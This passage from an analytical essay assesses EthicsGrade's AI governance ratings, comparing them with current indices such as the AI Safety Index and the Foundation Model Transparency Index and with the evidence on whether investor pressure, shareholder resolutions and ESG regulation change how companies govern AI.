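Personalisation also gives up a common standard, which Radclyffe accepted. He told Grady that any attempt to write one set of standards for the whole world would fail, and joked that EthicsGrade would have succeeded when both the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* used it to build an index for their readers. But he told The Georgian Impact Podcast that he wanted something like a fridge's energy label or a car's safety rating. Those labels work because every shopper sees the same one. A company graded B for one client and D for another can't put either grade on its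 product, and won't know which to show its board.

EthicsGrade compromised by publishing one set of grades for everybody and offering personalised ones to clients. This seems reasonable as long as all the grades are based on the same well-checked answers, although the public ones still reflected Radclyffe's view of the world.

### Rewarding disclosure

A rating based on public documents favours companies that publish a lot, which is a common objection to ESG ratings. *ESG Ratings* (2022), a review of the industry by the law firm Cadwalader, notes that large companies score higher on average. ESMA suggested that this is because they have the staff to answer agencies' surveys. The review also cites a Harvard study in which agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, with the gap between their best and worst ratings as much as 31% wider. Cadwalader, like Berg and his co-authors,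 was writing about ESG ratings in general, not EthicsGrade.

The objection does apply to EthicsGrade, though, and Radclyffe answered it when Tech Monitor asked about the low scores of Chinese companies. He agreed that the scores reflected a lack of transparency and not necessarily poor governance, but said, "If you're not willing to talk about your governance, your governance is fairly meaningless." He argued that governance has to include showing that controls exist and giving stakeholders a way to raise concerns.

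He is right about complaints, because nobody can use a complaints procedure they have never heard of. His argument is weaker for internal controls, because thorough software testing makes a bank's customers safer even if the bank never tells the public about it. A company's silence about its controls is a fair reason to trust it less, but doesn't prove that it has none.

The opposite case, in which a company might publish impressive documents and change nothing, is more worrying. Radclyffe knew this, and dismissed Samsung's and HSBC's published value statements as marketing. He suspected that senior people had got together with some sticky notes and agreed on "the six or seven least offensive words". EthicsGrade tried to guard against this by looking beyond principles for procedures. That helps, because it is harder to invent an ethics board with named members and a veto than to write that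 the company believes in fairness. But if the evidence for the board is the company's own website, an analyst still can't tell whether the board has ever stopped a project.

His other idea was to judge companies by the values they themselves profess. He told TechRound that EthicsGrade would publish companies' ratings alongside their stated values, so that users could see how well each company lived up to its own. This would be a good way to catch a company that boasts about privacy but has weak privacy controls. However, it also rewards modest promises, because an ambitious company may look hypocritical for falling slightly short, while one that promises nothing cannot fail. Checking whether a company lives up to its values also requires evidence of its conduct, such as complaints, court cases, leaks or product tests, and EthicsGrade asked mainly about the company's arrangements.

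### How others rate AI developers now

Current ratings of AI developers cover fewer companies than EthicsGrade did but look at more of what the companies' systems do. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. These include results from tests of the companies' models, such as whether they resist misuse and stay honest under pressure. Others cover safety incidents, military uses, whistleblower protection, and plans for controlling AI that might exceed human abilities. EthicsGrade's published material shows no comparable tests of models.

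Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave grades in their own areas. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, so the index has no fixed weights. It publishes the evidence and the companies' survey answers, so readers can see the material the experts saw.

The Future of Life Institute's index has some of EthicsGrade's weaknesses. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The index also reflects a particular view of AI policy, since one indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

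SaferAI, another non-profit, rates the documents in which developers say how they will manage catastrophic risks, so it is rating their promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade these documents, so agreement between the two should be treated as weak evidence that either is right.

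The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford, measures only what developers disclose, as its name indicates. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. New criteria and four newly added companies, all of which scored in the bottom half, may explain some of the drop in the average. The index's first edition also provides rare evidence of how much companies and raters disagree. Eight of the ten companies contested their draft scores, asking for 8.75 more points on average, and the researchers gave them 1.25, Fortune (2023) reported.

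None of these ratings covers the banks, carmakers and dating apps that EthicsGrade graded. The World Benchmarking Alliance comes closer with an assessment of 200 technology companies. Of these, 77 had public AI principles but only 24 explained how they governed AI internally. There is also still commercial interest in such ratings. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) describes a new venture, AIQA Global, that scores organisations' AI governance from 0 to 200 and is modelled partly on credit ratings.

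### New rules for ESG raters

ESG rating firms were largely unregulated when EthicsGrade was grading companies. An EU regulation passed in 2024 has applied since July 2026. It requires rating firms based in the EU to get authorisation from ESMA, manage their conflicts of interest, and publish their methods and data sources. Small firms face lighter rules. Firms that combine environmental, social and governance scores into one grade must disclose the weight of each. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed detailed rules in December 2025, and the British regime is due to start in June 2028.

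Neither regime is meant to make agencies agree. Cadwalader noted that the British regulator already held by 2022 that disagreement is not harmful in itself if agencies are open about their methods and data. An EU firm selling grades like EthicsGrade's today would have to explain much more about how it produced them, but it could still mark a company down because its website was blocked, as long as the firm's published method made that clear.

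## Whether investor pressure can make companies govern AI better

A grade changes nothing unless somebody with influence over the company reads it and acts. Radclyffe expected investors to do this. Put together from his papers and interviews, his argument runs as follows:

1. A company's use of AI can create liabilities that don't appear in its accounts, and its shareholders bear them.
2. Many investors have publicly committed themselves to taking such liabilities into account.
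3. They have too little data to do this for technology.
4. Grades supply the data and let investors compare companies.
5. Companies govern AI better, because a poor grade damages their reputation and makes capital more expensive.

Before EthicsGrade existed, Radclyffe (2019) suggested in *How To Rate Tech Giants On Ethics* that ESG ratings might nudge technology companies away from short-term gain. He later argued in techUK's *Comparing your Digital Ethics ratings to your competitors* that ratings put pressure on a company to improve because they compare it with its peers and its own past.

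Radclyffe told The Georgian Impact Podcast that he was not among those who think ESG investing beats the market, and admitted that this was a strange thing for the head of an ESG company to say. An investor who cares only about returns therefore needs some other reason to think that badly governed AI is expensive.

### What bad governance costs shareholders

The evidence that poor AI governance costs companies money is mixed. A-Team Insight supported the case for EthicsGrade with research by Sustainalytics, a large ESG rater, in which companies' stock returns were 8.7% lower a year after a cyberattack, but security is only one part of governing AI. In the same article, Radclyffe mentioned the outrage in Britain when an algorithm set school grades during the pandemic, but a public body with no shareholders was responsible for that failure.

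Facebook is a harder case for him. Its shares fell sharply in March 2018, when news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The shares recovered within about two months, and the $5 billion fine that followed in 2019 was roughly a month's revenue.

Radclyffe's better example is software for human resources. He told The Georgian Impact Podcast that a supplier may have thousands of corporate customers, which use its software to make decisions about millions of employees. The supplier could lose its business after a serious mistake, because those customers can leave. Shareholders probably bear the cost of bad AI governance at companies like this, but much less of it at a company whose users have nowhere else to go.

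### Banks, the ozone layer and slow regulators

Radclyffe drew parallels with finance after the 2008 crisis and with the environmental movement. He told BRINK News that Cambridge Analytica was technology's "hole in the ozone layer" moment, when ordinary people became aware of a danger but did not yet change their behaviour.

Both parallels support the case for regulation more than the case for investor pressure. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. Bank shareholders mostly went along with the risks banks took before the 2008 financial crisis, and afterward governments made banks hold more capital and pass stress tests. Carbon reporting fits Radclyffe's argument better, since investors asked companies for emissions data long before most laws required it.

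Radclyffe argued that regulators act late. He and his colleagues noted that the web cookie, the small file that lets a site recognise a visitor, dates from 1994, but GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect only in 2018. They estimated that at that pace nobody would enforce AI rules until the mid-2030s.

This exaggerates the delay, because the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995 and had rules on cookies from 2002, although they were weak. AI law has also moved faster, and the first bans in the EU's AI Act took effect in February 2025. Radclyffe predicted this, telling TechRound that the timescale for AI looked much more compressed. But if the law arrives sooner, there is less need for investors to make up for its absence.

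### Selling the shares or using them

Radclyffe told The Georgian Impact Podcast that companies that ignore ESG surveys increasingly face a higher cost of capital. This happens only if enough investors avoid a company's shares to lower their price, but other investors can buy those shares.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimated how much ESG investors change companies' cost of capital by avoiding their shares. The effect depends on how much money these investors control, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided companies' returns follow those of other companies. With realistic figures, the effect was too small to meaningfully change companies' investment decisions. Berk and van Binsbergen also examined companies whose ESG status had changed and could not detect an effect. They advised investors to keep the shares and use their votes.

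Large technology companies are especially hard to pressure by withholding capital. Alphabet, Google's parent, generated $164.7 billion in cash from its operations in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of its filings. It spent $91.4 billion of this on capital investment and $45.7 billion on buying back its own shares. A company that is returning money to shareholders has little reason to fear that they will refuse to provide more.

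The evidence for engagement is more encouraging. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Dimson, Karakaş and Li studied 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to change 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded in 18% of them. Success was more likely when the company had a reputation to protect, which supports Radclyffe. Share prices did unusually well after successes but not after failures. However, some companies that agreed may have already planned the change, and 18% is a modest rate for a manager that could choose its targets.

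Shareholder votes can matter too. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, cites a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which passing a governance proposal raised a company's share price by 1.3% more than market movements would explain. The study is strong because it compares proposals that narrowly passed with others that narrowly failed, and such companies should otherwise be much alike. McRitchie, who campaigns for shareholders' rights, also points to proxy access, which lets shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot and which spread from six companies to about 800.

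That is a large change in how companies behave. But proxy access is a single rule that a board can copy from another company, and anyone can check whether it has done so. It also gives shareholders more power, so they have a reason to vote for it. Good AI governance is harder to copy or check, and many of its benefits go to people other than shareholders.

The closest test of whether grading itself improves companies' conduct comes from Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit that works with investors and scores technology companies on how they treat users' rights. By the sixth edition of its ranking, none of 14 digital platforms had earned a passing grade, and its *Executive Summary* (2022) reports only "incremental strides in some areas". Amazon improved on more indicators than any other company and still came last (Ranking Digital Rights, 2022). Most of the platforms commented on their draft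 results, so they were paying some attention. Without a group of ungraded companies for comparison, it is impossible to know how much of the improvement the grades caused.

### AI on the ballot

Shareholders of American companies can file resolutions, including on AI. These usually ask for a report and are usually advisory, so a board may ignore one even if a majority supports it. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI resolutions fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The number of these resolutions reached double figures for the first time in 2026, so part of the fall may come from a wider mix of proposals, some poorly drafted.

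The most popular AI resolution at the three companies in 2026 asked Amazon how it would meet its climate targets while building data centres for AI. It received 18.4% of the vote, down from 20.1% the year before. Proposals about who should govern AI did much worse. One asked Alphabet to make its board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight and received 3.7%. Elsewhere, an AI proposal at IBM received 2.4%, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). Walmart investors also rejected a proposal about AI's effect on workers' well-being, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026).

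Boards usually replied that they were already dealing with the issue. When shareholders asked Meta in 2024 to report on AI-generated misinformation, the company pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and called the report unnecessary, according to Fortune (2024). Radclyffe complained about companies using principles this way, as a substitute for showing what they do. *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Shopify's board dismissed the proposal as a "solution in search of a problem".

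Companies that changed course because of one of these votes are hard to find. The analysis of Alphabet's meeting suggests one possible example, a board committee on risk and compliance that Alphabet created in October 2025 and later cited as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. But Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee earlier that year to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust troubles, so the change probably came from that lawsuit rather than from a vote on AI.

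Some large funds prefer to publish what they expect of companies and raise it with them privately. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, set out its views on responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to be open about how they use it and to manage the risks properly. EthicsGrade looked for much the same things. Because the fund's conversations with companies are private, there is little public evidence of how much they have achieved.

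Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless somebody has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. If so, a well-made rating could help by documenting the problem. This seems to me the most promising part of Radclyffe's case, but nobody appears to have tested whether shareholder resolutions win more votes when a company has a poor AI grade.

### Founders who can outvote everyone

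The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares with ten votes each. They control about 53% of the votes at Alphabet and 61% at Meta, so no resolution they oppose can pass. Radclyffe came closest to addressing this when he told The Georgian Impact Podcast that Facebook was too big if it couldn't find a way to consult its three billion users, but that criticism doesn't give investors a way to overrule its founder.

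It is more useful to leave those shares out and see how everyone else voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* does this by assuming that every ten-vote share backed the board.

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
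| Report on climate goals | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The founders blocked equal voting rights, which nearly all the other shareholders seem to want. But every AI proposal would have failed even without the founders' votes. Support was also low at Amazon, where each share has one vote and a climate resolution received 18.4%, close to the 22.6% estimated for a similar one at Alphabet. Founder control is a serious obstacle in principle, but for now most other shareholders don't want the AI proposals either.

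### Private companies and harm to outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers as private companies, with no public shareholders to file resolutions. Radclyffe's partial answer was that private investors apply pressure too. Heads of start-ups had told him their investors wanted them to be "more ESG". One had received a list of the United Nations' development goals and was "pulling his hair out" trying to relate them to his business. A private investor with a board seat can have far more influence than a pension fund that owns 0.1% of Alphabet, but this anecdote suggests that some private investors did not know what to ask for.

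A deeper problem is that shareholders may lose nothing when a company's AI hurts people who are not its customers, if nobody sues or complains loudly enough. Radclyffe replied that people who feel ignored eventually cost the company money. He cited Basecamp, a small software company where, he said, about a third of the staff had walked out because it had managed its relations with them badly. But skilled staff can hurt a company by leaving, whereas someone whom an algorithm has wrongly turned down for a job may never find out.

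Others have offered different answers. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal research, told the asset manager Schroders that investors should press social media companies to be more open, which would expose the companies to public scrutiny. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2022) proposed that clients expressly authorise their fund managers to put chosen ethical aims ahead of returns. This addresses the objection directly, since such investors would act even when the harm cost them nothing. But the centre accepted that the law would not let pension funds, which are among the investors Radclyffe most needed, put ethical aims ahead of returns.

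### The retreat from ESG

Radclyffe told Grady that investors had already made public ESG commitments. In the United States, that basis for pressure has weakened. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 a year earlier (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). The number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47% (EconoTimes, *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data*, 2026). But average support for proposals of all kinds rose to 27.9% (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026), so investors have not entirely lost interest in voting against boards.

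Getting a proposal onto the ballot is also becoming harder. Staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, stopped ruling on most requests from companies to exclude proposals. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that requires companies to include qualifying proposals. McRitchie warns that shareholders would then depend on state law and on bylaws that boards can often change on their own.

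This may pass eventually. Anna Lungley, who has worked on sustainability for decades, said in London Business School's *Think Ahead podcast Season 3 Episode 1 transcript* that it "may go underground, but it never goes away". But a recovery that takes decades doesn't help a ratings firm that has to pay its staff this year.

A better reply is that the votes suggest people who dislike ESG may still want to know how a company governs its AI. Anti-ESG proposals made up about a fifth of those voted on in 2026, and none passed. The most popular AI proposal at Alphabet, on training data, came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. This fits Radclyffe's view that clients with opposite politics could use the same data.

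### How his forecasts have fared

The 2020 white paper predicted that investors and consumers would soon want ratings of digital ethics. For investors, this prediction was early at best. After the release of ChatGPT, Buckley, then an analyst at EthicsGrade, wrote that ESG discussions had so far neglected AI and digital governance. EthicsGrade soon moved from rating companies to helping them fill in questionnaires. Investors now ask about AI much more often, but in the resolutions they ask particular companies about particular problems, which is quite different from buying a general grade.

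Radclyffe was more cautious about consumers when he spoke to The Georgian Impact Podcast in 2021. He thought many people would keep choosing phones by price or design, and some, "people maybe more like me", would also consider the maker's AI ethics. AI has no common label like the energy sticker on a fridge, so even those people would have to do their own research.

Radclyffe also expected the AI Act to work like ESG regulation. He told TechRound that companies would have to disclose how they manage risk and quality, and hoped that agreed measures of performance would follow, so that outsiders could compare companies. He was right that the Act would require risk and quality management for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring. But most of the detailed documentation goes to regulators and assessors. The public gets a short entry in an EU database, from which an investor could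 learn what a system is for but little about how well the company controls it.

Those duties have not started. A postponement proposed by the Commission came into force on 27 July 2026, just before they were due to apply, according to Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope. The duties are largely unchanged, and Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has mainly gained time.

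Other disclosure rules went ahead. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). This helps people talking to a chatbot but gives investors almost no information about governance. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have also had to publish a summary of their training data. This overlaps with what shareholders sought from Alphabet in the training-data resolution, which won 12% of the vote there.
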